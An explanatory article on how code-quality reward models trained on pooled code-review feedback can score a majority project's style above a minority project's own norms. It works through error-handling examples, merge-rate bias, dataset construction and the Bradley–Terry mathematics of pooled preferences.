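# Code-quality reward models trained on pooled reviews, and how they can penalize minority project norms

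## Project norms, code review and reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of work. AI developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's outputs. A code-quality reward model is meant to score source code on qualities that automated tests mostly miss, such as readability and ease of maintenance. Code review is an obvious source of these judgments because reviewers on public software projects comment on, correct, accept and reject proposed changes every day.

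Code reviewers judge a change by the standards of their own project, and those standards differ between projects. A pooled reward model is a single model trained on review feedback from many projects. If most of those projects handle errors one way, the model may learn to score that way as better code everywhere, including in projects that chose the opposite.

### Project norms

A project norm is one project's requirement or settled convention for how contributors write, test or document changes. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a norm into four parts: a rule, a scope (the files it governs), a condition that activates it, and an exception if there is one. For example, a project may have the instruction "For new tests, use pytest" (a Python testing tool). The rule is to use pytest, the scope is the folder of tests, and the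 condition is that the contributor is adding a test. This norm has no exception. Someone who rewrote all the old tests in pytest would be misreading the norm, which applies only to new ones.

The scope of a norm is just as easy to get wrong in error handling. In Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, functions that pick one item from a list, such as the first or the largest, return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. Not every Jinja function that reduces a list to one value does this. `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string, so He and colleagues limit the norm to functions that select an item.

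For *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014), Allamanis, Barr and colleagues built Naturalize, a tool that learns naming and formatting habits from a project's code, and sent some of its suggestions to open-source projects. The developers of JUnit, a Java testing framework, rejected a suggestion to rename a variable from `e` to `t` because "we should consistently use e." The researchers then showed them the places in JUnit's code that had prompted the suggestion, and the developers corrected those too. JUnit's code had drifted from the project's norm, so Naturalize learned the wrong name from it.

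Allamanis and colleagues described conventions as a consensus that emerges inside a project out of many small choices. They distinguished laws, which a project states and enforces, from mores, which its programmers follow without anyone having written them down. Naturalize scores a snippet of code by its average log-probability per token under a language model trained on a particular codebase *A*:

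s(y, P_A) = (1/N) · log P_A(y)

Here y is the snippet and N is its length in tokens. The subscript matters because the same snippet can score well in one project and badly in another. Averaging the local model with a second one trained on many projects raised accuracy by about 3% for variable and type names and about 10% for method calls, when the tool made suggestions at 60% of the possible places. Pooling is therefore reasonable, since projects have a lot in common and a single project offers few examples. But a pooled reward model given no information about the project lacks the local term that the averaged score kept.

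A minority norm is a project norm that most projects in the training data do not share. Some minority norms are bad habits, and whether a particular norm deserves deference is a separate question.

### One function, written two ways

Suppose that most projects in the training data raise an exception when something fails, and that a minority return a value that reports success or error. (The split is a supposition for the sake of the example. It does not come from a count.) Here is a small Python function in the majority's style:

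```python
def find_user(users, user_id):
    if user_id not in users:
        raise UserNotFound(user_id)
    return users[user_id]
```

And in the minority's, where `Ok` and `Err` are small wrapper types that the project defines:

```python
def find_user(users, user_id):
    if user_id not in users:
        return Err(UserNotFound(user_id))
    return Ok(users[user_id])
```

An exception interrupts the program and passes up through the calling functions until one of them catches it. This makes failure hard to ignore and keeps the code for the successful case short, but a caller cannot see from the function's result that it might fail. A returned `Err` shows the failure in the result, and a type checker can flag callers that forget to handle it. Every caller then has to unwrap the result, which is often worthwhile where failure is routine, as a missing user may well be.

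Problems arise mainly when a project mixes exceptions with returned `Ok` and `Err` values. If all the callers expect `Ok` or `Err`, an exception bypasses the code meant to handle the failure. Callers that expect exceptions may instead treat a returned `Err` as a valid result, such as a user. Which version is better code therefore depends on the functions around it.

Code written in different styles can pass the same tests. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents (AI models that read a codebase, edit it and run commands) a closely related choice in a small web application. A new function could return a "404 not found" response directly or raise an error for central code to turn into that response, and the hidden tests accepted both. With no similar function in the codebase to copy, the agents returned the response directly in all 60 runs. Returning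 is the common default in this kind of code, so "most code raises" is not a universal rule.

### What code review leaves behind

A contributor proposes a change to a project as a pull request. Reviewers read it, comment on particular lines and ask for revisions. The contributor revises it, sometimes several times, and the project's maintainers then merge the pull request or close it.

Allamanis and colleagues describe one such exchange at Microsoft in February 2014. A developer submitted a functionally correct class. A second developer objected that the parameter names `res` and `str` conveyed too little and that one line was too long. The version added to the codebase used `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. Such comments were common. In a random sample of 169 Microsoft reviews, 38% contained feedback about conventions and 24% about naming. The sample covers one company, years before coding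 agents, but it shows that a fair part of what reviewers write concerns house style.

Review feedback consists of a code review's comments, requested changes, follow-up edits, and decision to merge or close. A follow-up edit is especially useful for training because it provides two versions of the same code and an implied judgment about which is better. Other feedback is harder to interpret. For example, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,791 review comments written by AI agents, counts a comment as resolved when the contributor, a reviewer or a maintainer marks its thread as resolved, which does not show whether that person agreed with the comment.

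*CodeReviewBench* (2026) collects review comments from public GitHub activity daily, along with what developers did in response. Its conclusion suggests using the data to build reward signals for coding agents. An early fine-tuning experiment in the paper indicates that a model can learn from the labels.

The Qwen Team (2026) point out in *The Verification Horizon* that tests cover only a small part of what people want from code, and the real intent behind a pull request may depend on project conventions or maintainers' expectations. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further and call disregard for a project's conventions, internal tools and architecture the root cause when maintainers reject working code from agents. They argue this more than they measure it, since their experiment covers seven test tasks in one internal codebase.

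### From preference pairs to a reward

Developers usually build a reward model by changing a language model's output from text to a single number. They train it on preference pairs, each containing two versions of a piece of code, one marked as preferred. If a reviewer in a minority project asks for `find_user` to return `Err` instead of raising an exception, and the contributor complies, the revised version is marked as preferred over the original.

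The reward gap, g, is the score of one version minus the score of the other. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap into a probability that people would prefer the first version:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

When two versions of the code have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. When the scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring version has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which raises the scores of preferred versions and lowers those of rejected ones. If pairs from different projects conflict and nothing in the input distinguishes the projects, the fitted score gap favors the preference that more pairs support.

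In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled more than 350,000 preference pairs for code, using a method that mines merged single-file changes on GitHub, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models score code on correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. They have no separate criterion for conformity to a particular project's norms.

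A reward model can be used to train the model that writes the code, called the policy, or to select among its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a task several times, the reward model scores the attempts, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In selection, the policy stays as it is and writes several candidates, and the developers' software keeps the one with the highest score. *CodeScaler* (2026) presents a code reward model for both uses. It reports a gain of 14.64 points over the base model from reinforcement learning without any test cases, and selection about as good as test-based selection at a tenth of the delay. A bias toward one style would affect only the outputs that pass through the selector if the reward model were used for selection, but training would alter the policy for every later user.

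In practice, quality scores are rarely used alone. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a systematic review of 628 studies, reports that rewarding only quality tends to produce degenerate code, such as empty or trivial programs, and that the training methods that avoid this also reward correctness. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026), an AI grader ranks the solutions that pass the tests, and the training algorithm shifts credit toward the better ones. The grader is not a model trained on pooled reviews, but such a model would matter in the same setup, because if both versions of `find_user` pass the tests, the quality score alone determines which style the training reinforces.

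### A chain of four claims

The suspected failure needs all four of these to hold:

1. Projects disagree about how to write code.
2. The pooled reward model cannot tell which project it is judging, or does not use what it can tell.
3. It therefore gives the majority's style the higher score.
4. Training on that score changes the code that the agent writes.

It is easy to show that projects disagree about code style. Allamanis and colleagues found 349 different configuration files for a single Java code formatter in one collection of open-source projects, and at least 167 unmerged variants of the Ruby style guide. The evidence here on error handling is more limited and consists of cases like Jinja's.

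Whether the reward model can tell projects apart depends on the project context it is given, such as surrounding code, the contribution guide, configuration and history. For `find_user`, a few neighbouring functions that return `Err` should be enough to indicate the project's convention. Without any such clue, the model will almost inevitably score raising an exception higher if the projects that raise exceptions also supply most of the relevant pairs. Most of the uncertainty about the reward model is therefore about what context it gets and whether it learns to use it.

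The evidence on the effect of training is indirect and mixed. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a model built to answer database problems in five different styles. After reinforcement learning with a common type of penalty for straying from the original model, most of its answers fell into a single style. A different penalty greatly reduced the effect. So training can wipe out stylistic variety, though the reward in that line of work checks answers and does not measure reviewers' taste. A loss of variety after training therefore does not by itself show that the reward model caused it.

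Zhu and colleagues, however, found that agents readily drop their habits when the existing code consistently does something else. Their training had not stopped them from following local conventions. Across six implementation choices, the agents followed the existing code over their own default in 359 of 360 runs. For error handling, they switched from always returning to always raising.

The chain could cause two different harms. Override means writing or preferring the majority's style where the project's own norm requires another, and a reviewer can spot it in a single pull request. Homogenization means that coding styles differ less between projects, which is visible only when someone compares many of them. Either can occur without the other. An agent that follows every established norm may still fill new projects, which have no norms yet, with its own defaults, and Zhu and colleagues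 found that all four of their agents, from two companies, had the same default on every choice. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, report that naming styles are less diverse among recently created GitHub projects, with marked declines around 2023–2024 in several programming languages. Their data are observational and cannot show whether AI tools caused the decline, let alone whether reward models did.

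As of early December 2026, the preprint literature appears to contain no experiment that tests the whole chain. Such an experiment would have to train a reward model on reviews from projects with known norms and check its reward gaps on the minority projects. It would then have to train one policy with those scores and a matched policy without them, and compare the code they write in the same projects. Companies that train coding agents may have done this privately. Such a study would be a departure from common research practice. Of the 124 studies in Kadam's review that train models for better code, only 15 measured any quality besides the one they were trying to improve. The experiment closest to the error-handling example, by Zhu and colleagues, doesn't involve a reward model.

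## Turning reviews from many projects into training data

To turn review histories into preference pairs, a reward model's developers must decide which traces of review count as judgments, how to pair code for comparison, which projects to include, how much weight to give each, and what information about the projects to give the model. Any of these decisions can bias the data toward majority norms. Researchers have measured some of the distortions in merge decisions, but the effects on coding style are mostly inferred from how people built their datasets. The best documented of these datasets is the one Paul and colleagues used to train Themis, their code reward models.

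### Merge decisions and lenient projects

The decision to merge or close a pull request is the easiest signal to collect, because GitHub records it for every pull request and nobody has to interpret any text. A builder can train a model to predict merging and use the prediction as a quality score. But the decision also depends on many things besides the code.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, fitted statistical models to 40,214 pull requests by people and coding agents. Attributes of the submitter, such as past reviewing activity and number of followers, accounted for 69% of the explanatory power for people's pull requests and 76% for agents'. The size of the change and its commits accounted for about 4% in both groups. One of the submitter attributes was whether the submitter also integrated the change. When they did, the odds of merging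 were about 219 times higher for people and 5,419 times higher for agents. The submitter and the integrator were the same in 58% of the merged human pull requests and 78% of the merged agent ones, so those merges may not reflect a second person's opinion of the code.

Merge rates also vary by project. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 attempts by coding agents to fix slow or wasteful code in 582 repositories (where projects keep their code and its history). Repositories that had merged at most 40% of previously decided agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged more than about 90% accepted 84%. The kind of inefficiency and the presence of tests did not distinguish merged fixes from rejected ones. Reviewers gave no reason for 61% of the rejections, and in 37 cases the agent Devin closed its own pull request with a standard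 message about inactivity. These are correlations, and a repository that merges most agent work may receive better agent work. Still, Qi and colleagues advise anyone who uses merging as a quality label to control for the repository's history with the agent.

A pooled model can easily mistake a project's leniency for the quality of its style. Suppose project A always raises exceptions and merges 950 of 1,000 pull requests. Project B always returns `Ok` or `Err` and merges 300 of 1,000, perhaps because it has few reviewers or is strict about new features. Every contributor follows the house style, so neither project has ever rejected anything for its error handling. Now fit a merge predictor to both projects, with style as its only input. The best it can do is reproduce the merge rate that goes with each style. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of merged divided by closed), the result is:

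| Project | Style | Merged | Closed | Log-odds of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | raises an exception | 950 | 50 | ln(950/50) = +2.94 |
| B | returns `Ok` or `Err` | 300 | 700 | ln(300/700) = −0.85 |

If the builder uses these numbers as scores, the reward gap in favor of raising is 3.79. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap to a predicted 98% chance that people prefer the version that raises, although no reviewer in either project has expressed such a preference.

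If B were the lenient project, the same predictor would favor `Err` instead. So differences in leniency hurt a minority norm only if the projects that follow it tend to merge less, and whether they do is an open question. Giving the predictor more inputs does not fix this by itself, because imports, naming habits and licence headers can all identify a project and so act as proxies for its merge rate.

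Project A's merge rate is not unusual. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about 141,000 pull requests. Of these, 71% came from repositories that merge at least 85% of the pull requests they receive, and 14% came from repositories that merge less than 30%. Their final analysis compares several ways of predicting merges, using 44,751 pull requests from 594 repositories. They score each predictor by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen merged pull request above a randomly chosen closed one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

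| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| The repository's merge rate and nothing else | 0.706 |
| Features that a program can compute | 0.576 |
| Written criteria that a language model scores | 0.615 |
| Programs and written criteria together | 0.632 |
| Programs, on repositories absent from training | 0.549 |
| Written criteria, on repositories absent from training | 0.596 |
| Written criteria, comparing pull requests within one repository | 0.577 |

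The repository alone predicted whether a pull request was merged better than both sets of features describing the change. Within repositories, the written criteria still beat chance in 69% of cases. The most useful criteria concerned substantive practice: whether the change includes tests, whether those tests match the code it touches, and how it handles dependencies. Merge decisions therefore contain some, but not much, information about norms that many projects share.

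Spangher and colleagues have retracted an earlier, more favorable result, in which the written criteria scored 0.734 and a model trained on the text of the pull requests scored 0.749. They had made four mistakes. They had tested the features on the same data they fitted them to, left duplicate and contradictory records in the table, and pooled the repositories even though 51% of the variation in outcomes lay between repositories. They had also split the text model's data at random, which put exact copies of some pull requests in both the training and test sets. On that split, the repository's merge rate alone scored 0.794, higher than the text model. When they retrained the text model and tested it on repositories it had not seen, it scored 0.584. Some of the drop comes from removing the copies, and the model was weak and read only the beginning of long changes, so the paper does not include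 its results among the findings. But anyone who had used the original model as a reward would have been rewarding code largely for coming from a project with a high merge rate.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of predicted merges that are real with the share of real merges that the model finds.) The inputs included description length, the number of changed lines and the repository's popularity, with no analysis of what the code does. Pansuriya and colleagues balanced merged and closed pull requests across the test rounds but did not separate repositories, so the same repository could appear in both training and test data. They warn that a strong pooled score may reflect effects specific to particular repositories. F1 can also be high simply because most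 pull requests succeed. If 86% of them merge, predicting "merge" every time scores 0.92. These problems don't rule out using the model to sort a queue of incoming pull requests, which is the paper's goal, but they make its scores weak evidence that a model recognizes good code.

### Comments and follow-up edits

A review comment is more specific than a merge decision. A comment such as "We return `Err` in this module" identifies the norm and roughly where it applies, which a closed pull request never does. But a comment is at most a complaint about one version of the code, so dataset builders tend to want the edit that followed.

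Builders can also check comments and edits against each other. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write review comments. One of its rewards depended on whether a second model, given the comment, produced the edit the developers had actually made. That reward scores comments, not code, but a builder could apply the same idea to data collection by discarding comments that have no recognizable connection to the next edit.

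When a training pair comes from an edit, a reward model learns only from what differs between the two versions. Ben Sghaier and colleagues give the example of a function that fetches a user's data, where the improved version replaces several lines with one. Both versions return an empty dictionary when the user does not exist, so using them as a preference pair would favor the shorter code but provide no evidence on how to report a missing user. Reviewers on a project that raises exceptions or returns `Err` would object to both versions.

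Edits are also selective, since reviewers correct only what contributors get wrong and automatic checks miss. This could make minority norms either more or less common in the training data. Popular checking tools tend to include rules for common conventions, so contributors may fix violations of a majority norm before review, leaving no comment and no pair. Contributors who are used to raising exceptions will presumably break an `Err` project's norm more often than the reverse. Minority norms might therefore be better represented in reviewers' corrections than in code as a whole. But a project's regular contributors already know its norm and generate few corrections, while a newcomer may give up when asked to rewrite every error path, and an abandoned pull request has no corrected version. All of this is inference, but a builder could test it by counting corrections per pull request in projects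 whose error-handling norm is known.

### Pairs from within one project

Pairing changes from the same project removes the leniency error. To see why, write the log-odds that project *p* merges a change *x* as

a_p + q(x) + b·s(x)

Here a_p is the project's general leniency and q(x) stands for the other qualities of the change. The variable s(x) is 1 if the code raises an exception and 0 if it returns `Err`, and b is the effect of that choice. Now take two changes, x₁ and x₂, from the same project. Given that the project merged exactly one of them, the probability that it merged x₁ is

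1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = q(x₁) − q(x₂) + b·(s(x₁) − s(x₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but a_p has dropped out. In projects A and B, both sides of every pair also have the same style, so b drops out too. The pairs correctly contain no evidence about error handling, since no reviewer offered any.

The cancellation assumes that a project is equally lenient toward every change. Real projects are more lenient toward contributors they know, and their leniency changes over the years. Spangher and colleagues partly address this by matching each merged pull request to a closed one from the same repository. The two must be within 20% of each other in changed lines, within two files and within a year. They also drop any repository where the typical merged and typical closed pull request are more than 12 months apart. They do not match on who submitted the change, though the findings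 of Yoshioka and colleagues suggest this would be worth doing.

Pairs from the same project do seem to contain judgments that a model can recover. Qi and colleagues took 40 pairs, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, and hid the outcomes from a language model acting as judge. The judge picked the merged fix 33 times. It tended to describe the rejected fix as harder to read or as adding machinery the problem did not need. The sample is small, but the judge did better than any single feature the researchers had measured, including the share of deleted lines, which pointed to the merged fix in only 24 pairs.

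Merged and rejected changes are hard to compare because they usually solve different problems. Comparing the code before and after a reviewer's request avoids this, because both versions attempt the same task. These before-and-after pairs are probably the best signal available for style.

Majority projects supply more pairs, and pairing cannot fix that. If reviewers in projects that raise exceptions make 90 corrections from `Err` to an exception, and reviewers in `Err` projects make 10 in the opposite direction, all 100 pairs are right for the projects they came from. But without information about the project, the model learns to prefer exceptions. Pooling merge decisions can create a preference that no reviewer held, whereas here the majority's reviewers do hold the preference, and the mistake is applying it to other projects.

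### Which projects to admit

Paul and colleagues describe their selection in unusual detail. They searched public GitHub archives for commits (saved changes to a project) that altered exactly one file in repositories with an open licence. For each of their five quality criteria, they used a list of search terms to find examples, then trained a classifier on those examples to find more. They kept commits that came from merged pull requests and that nobody had later reverted. The repositories had to have at least 15 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 5 contributors and 10 issues, which they treat as a reasonable proxy for good engineering practice. Several language models then had to agree that each change had one clear purpose. Finally, a language model wrote a task description for each change.

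This process produced 126,586 pairs, in which the file after the commit counts as better than the file before it. The rest of the more than 350,000 pairs came from other sources, including programming contests, code-search data, deliberately inserted bugs and artificial security fixes. So at most about a third of the collection reflects what projects accepted into their own code. Even for those pairs, the evidence of human approval is that the change was merged, and a contributor may have made it without any reviewer asking for it.

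The low popularity thresholds remove personal projects and tiny libraries, and their effect on norms is hard to guess. Company codebases are missing because the archives are public. The licence list has a clearer effect because it omits versions 2 and 3 of the GNU General Public License. Version 2 covers the Linux kernel and Git, so the selection leaves out some very large projects with their own established coding styles.

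The single-file rule probably matters more for error handling than the thresholds do. Changing `find_user` from raising an exception to returning `Err` means changing every caller, so if any caller is in another file, the rule excludes the commit. Renaming a variable inside a function changes only one file, so the rule allows it. The data will therefore underrepresent agreements about how parts of a program fit together, relative to norms that a contributor can satisfy within one file.

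The search terms are another possible source of bias. The terms for readability and maintainability include "pep8", "style guide", "coding standards" and "convention". PEP 8 is the general style guide for Python, so a commit that mentions it will usually move code toward the community standard. "Convention" could just as well retrieve a change toward a local norm. The error-handling terms include "handle exception" and "omitted exception" but none that names a returned result type, although "handle error" could match either style. The terms only provide examples for the classifier, which may generalize beyond them. Counting how many of the selected commits use each style would be an easy way to check for this bias.

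Requiring several language models to agree is a sensible way to remove muddled commits, but it risks misjudging commits that follow a project's local norms. The models rated each change from 1 to 5 based on the old file, the new file and the commit message. If a commit replaces an exception with `Err` because the rest of the project returns `Err`, the raters don't have the files that show why. Unless the commit message explains the change, they may rate it as a pointless complication. Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the four agents in the error-handling experiment by Zhu and colleagues all had the same defaults. The rating instructions reserve the top score for changes that are specific rather than generic advice for any codebase, which could protect a local norm if the raters had enough of the project to recognize one.

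A dataset's cutoff date also limits which conventions it contains. Paul and colleagues trained on commits from before March 2019, so their commit pairs include almost no examples of conventions that spread through a language community after that, however many projects follow them today.

### How much each project counts

If every pair counts equally, a project's influence is proportional to the number of pairs it supplies. Suppose 40 small projects raise exceptions and supply 50 pairs each, while one very active project returns `Err` and supplies 5,000. The active project provides 71% of the pairs, so the reward model will favor `Err`, even though only one of the 41 projects uses it. If the builder gives every project the same total weight, the preference reverses. The right weighting depends on whether the score should represent each project equally or reflect the volume of reviewing. A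 cap on pairs per project is a common-sense compromise, but setting it still involves choosing whose norms prevail.

The filtering steps that Paul and colleagues list include no limit on samples per repository. The steps do include removing near-duplicate samples, which helps because developers copy popular code between projects, and each copy would otherwise add weight to its style.

Balancing outcomes within each project also changes how much weight each project gets. For one version of their dataset, Spangher and colleagues kept equal numbers of merged and closed pull requests from each repository. In the example above, this would keep 50 of each from A and 300 of each from B. Both projects would then have a merge rate of 50%, so both styles would have log-odds of zero and the leniency error would disappear. But B would supply six times as much data as A, where before they supplied the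 same amount. The procedure also requires at least 10 merged and 10 closed pull requests per repository, which excludes small projects that close almost nothing, whatever their norms. This requirement reduced the dataset version to 7,776 pull requests from 239 repositories.

A builder who knows which projects hold a minority norm can give extra weight to pairs from those projects. Once the two styles have equal total weight, the model scores them equally. If the minority style gets more weight than that, the model begins to penalize the majority's style in the majority's own projects. No weighting makes a single preference correct in both groups of projects, so the model needs input that differs between them to score both correctly.

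### What the model receives about the project

Spangher and colleagues follow the rule that any variable identifying a text's source, such as its repository, should be controlled for and never used as a feature. This is sound when the aim is to find out what people value in general, because a repository's name reveals its merge rate. But a reward that should respect local norms depends on project context, which the rule removes. One can avoid this conflict by giving the model project context but taking the labels from within-project pairs. Both versions in a pair then have the same context, so it cannot raise one version's score over the other's just by indicating a lenient project. It can affect the reward gap only by changing which version is better in that project.

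According to the prompts in its appendices, Themis gives its reward model a description of the quality criteria, a task description and the code to score, but not the repository's name, contribution guide, configuration or neighbouring files. The criterion for readability and maintainability mentions "consistent formatting and style guidelines" but does not supply any project's guidelines. Naming the criterion helps the model distinguish readability from speed or security, but does not tell it which norms a project follows.

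The generated task descriptions make the project even harder to infer. Paul and colleagues told a language model to act as a writer of programming problems and to imitate, for example, a contest question, a university assignment, a Stack Overflow post or a web search. The description had to be equally likely to lead a developer to either version of the code, and it could not refer to the specific constructs in them. These rules are sensible because the description might otherwise give away the answer. But for `find_user`, they also exclude the sentence "this project returns `Err` when a lookup fails", which would settle which version is right.

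The code itself probably gives the model some context. The pairs appear to consist of whole files, within a limit of 4,096 tokens for the full sample, so other functions that return `Err` can help only if they are in the same file as `find_user`. In a new file, the model has no such examples. The code also shows which programming language the project uses, and conventions differ by language. Go functions ordinarily return errors, while Python functions ordinarily raise exceptions. A model can learn a separate default for each language, so what matters to a Python project is what most Python projects do. That makes some apparent conflicts between projects harmless, but it doesn't help the Python project that has chosen to return `Err`.

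The largest Themis model chose the preferred version in 87.59% of pairs on the readability and maintainability part of the benchmark that Paul and colleagues built. The test commits came from different repositories than the training commits and from later dates, so this is evidence that the model can judge code from unfamiliar projects. But 1,371 of the 1,499 pairs came from the same mining process as the training data, and the model's accuracy on those was 90.23%. The other 128 came from NoFunEval, an existing collection of Python maintainability fixes checked by a code-analysis tool. The model's accuracy on those was 59.38%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs.

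Making the model larger did not close the gap. The smallest Themis model, with about a fiftieth of the parameters, scored 80.01% on the mined pairs and 65.62% on NoFunEval. NoFunEval has only 128 pairs, so the smaller model's apparent lead on it may be chance. But the larger model's ten-point gain on the mined pairs did not carry over to NoFunEval, which suggests that some of what it learned is specific to how Paul and colleagues selected their commits. These figures also do not separate projects by norm. If nine in ten test pairs about error handling came from projects that raise exceptions, a model that always preferred exceptions would be 90% accurate on those pairs overall but wrong on every pair from the other projects.

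## What one reward model learns when projects disagree

A reward model that is wrong on every pair from the minority projects can still be the best fit to the pooled data. Bradley–Terry training turns the share of comparisons that favor one version of the code over another into a difference in score, and a share averaged over many projects may not match the share in any one project.

### The gap that fits pooled comparisons best

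The reward model gives version y of the code a score r(x, y), where x is everything else in the model's input. The reward gap between two versions is g = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and the Bradley–Terry probability that a reviewer prefers y₁ is σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where σ is the logistic function. Adding 10 to both scores leaves this probability unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same x.

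Suppose that many training comparisons set the `find_user` that raises an exception against the one that returns `Err`, and that a fraction p of them favor the exception. Training looks for the gap with the lowest average loss:

L(g) = −p · ln σ(g) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this loss is σ(g) − p, which is zero when σ(g) = p. Solving for the gap gives

g = ln(p / (1 − p))

So the fitted gap is the log-odds of the preference in the data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that Bradley–Terry training brings the predicted preferences as close as it can to the actual frequencies for each input, even if the people comparing do not share one set of scores. If the input omits something that affected their choices, the frequencies are averages over it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell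 (2023) call such missing information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

Now put numbers on the running example (all of them invented). Projects that raise exceptions supply 90% of the comparisons, and projects that return `Err` supply 10%. Reviewers in each group prefer their own project's style 95% of the time. The other 5% allows for mistakes and for pairs where something else about the code decided the matter. If the model cannot see which project a pair came from, the preference for exceptions in its data is

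p = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

and the fitted gap is ln(0.86/0.14) = +1.82. In an `Err` project, the correct gap is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. The model's gap has the wrong sign and is off by almost 5. In an exception project the correct gap is +2.94, so the pooled model understates the preference there too, but at least it ranks the two versions correctly.

The model was fitted correctly. The gap of +1.82 accurately estimates what a reviewer drawn at random from the pool would say, and collecting ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions would only make that estimate more precise.

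### Does the majority always win?

People often summarize this by saying that a pooled model "learns the majority's preference". *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a typical statement of the idea: if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will optimize for directness. That is right in the simplest case. Let m be the share of comparisons from exception projects and q the probability that a reviewer prefers the local style, the same in both groups. Then

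p − 1/2 = (2m − 1)(2q − 1) / 2

As long as reviewers favor their own style at all (q above 1/2), the sign of the gap depends only on whether m exceeds one half, and q affects only its size. With a 60/40 split and q = 0.95, the gap is a modest +0.36.

The formula holds only if both groups are equally firm in their preferences. If the split stays at 90/10 and the `Err` reviewers stay at 95%, but reviewers in exception projects prefer exceptions only 55% of the time, the pooled preference for exceptions is 0.90 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.50, and the fitted gap is zero. If the majority were any less firm, the model would favor `Err` everywhere, and the exception projects would get the wrong score. This pattern is plausible because a Python project that defines its own `Ok` and `Err` types has chosen to depart from the default, and its reviewers may well enforce that choice more strictly than others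 enforce the default, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Even with two styles, the model learns an average weighted by the number of comparisons and by how consistently reviewers choose. The common phrase also omits the most important condition in practice, that the model can't distinguish the groups.

### A clue to the project's norm

Suppose the input now includes the top of the file, where some files import a result type. This import appears in 80% of the comparisons from `Err` projects. It also appears in 5% of those from exception projects, perhaps because a library they use returns such values. When the import is present, the chance that the project returns `Err` is

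(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

The preference for exceptions among these comparisons is 0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.374, and the gap is −0.52. The same calculation for files without the import, and for a model that knows the norm outright, gives the other rows:

| What the input reveals | Share of comparisons | Chance that the project returns `Err` | Preference for the exception | Best-fitting gap |
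|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the project | 100% | 0.10 | 0.86 | +1.82 |
| The import is present | 12.5% | 0.64 | 0.374 | −0.52 |
| The import is absent | 87.5% | 0.02 | 0.93 | +2.58 |
| The norm: return `Err` | 10% | 1 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| The norm: raise an exception | 90% | 0 | 0.95 | +2.94 |

When the input includes the import, the model ranks `Err` higher, as it should in a minority project. But a gap of −0.52 corresponds to only a 63% preference for `Err`. The score also covers other qualities, so if the model adds 0.6 to the exception version for being shorter, that version scores higher overall.

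The clue makes things worse for some files. One in five comparisons from `Err` projects lacks the import, and there the gap rises from +1.82 to +2.58, because a missing import is evidence of an exception project. For the few exception projects that have the import, the gap falls from +1.82 to −0.52. The clue is well worth having on balance, but an average improvement can hide worse scores for a group of minority files.

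Before any clue, the odds in this pool are nine to one against a comparison coming from an `Err` project, so a clue gives the gap the right sign only if it is more than nine times as common in `Err` projects as in exception projects. The import is 16 times as common, which is enough. If `Err` projects supplied only 1% of the comparisons, the same import would leave the gap at about +1.55, which has the wrong sign. Rare norms therefore need stronger evidence than common ones. In the original pool, a second clue of equal strength, independent of the first within each group, would move the gap to −2.43, most of the way to the correct value. A few neighboring functions that return `Err` might do as much, although functions in one file are hardly independent.

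Pooling therefore causes the error only when the input does not show the project's norm clearly enough, or when the model fails to use that information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues accidentally found a case where pooling did no damage. They wanted to study hidden context using Anthropic's chatbot comparisons, in which people had judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Models trained on both parts applied the standard that matched the kind of prompt instead of averaging the two, because people had collected the harmlessness comparisons mostly with prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. To hide the context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer indicated which standard applied.

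Without the clue, the model trained on both sets of labels averaged the two standards. The researchers tested each model on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules), where one response was safe and the other harmful. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. This is among the most direct evidence that whether pooling does damage depends on what information the input contains, though it comes from chat and involves two standards, not hundreds of projects.

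### Whether reward models use what they are shown

The table gives the best possible gap for each input. A real reward model may do worse, because it has to notice the import and connect it to the choice between exceptions and `Err`. Researchers have tested this ability on chat responses, with mixed results.

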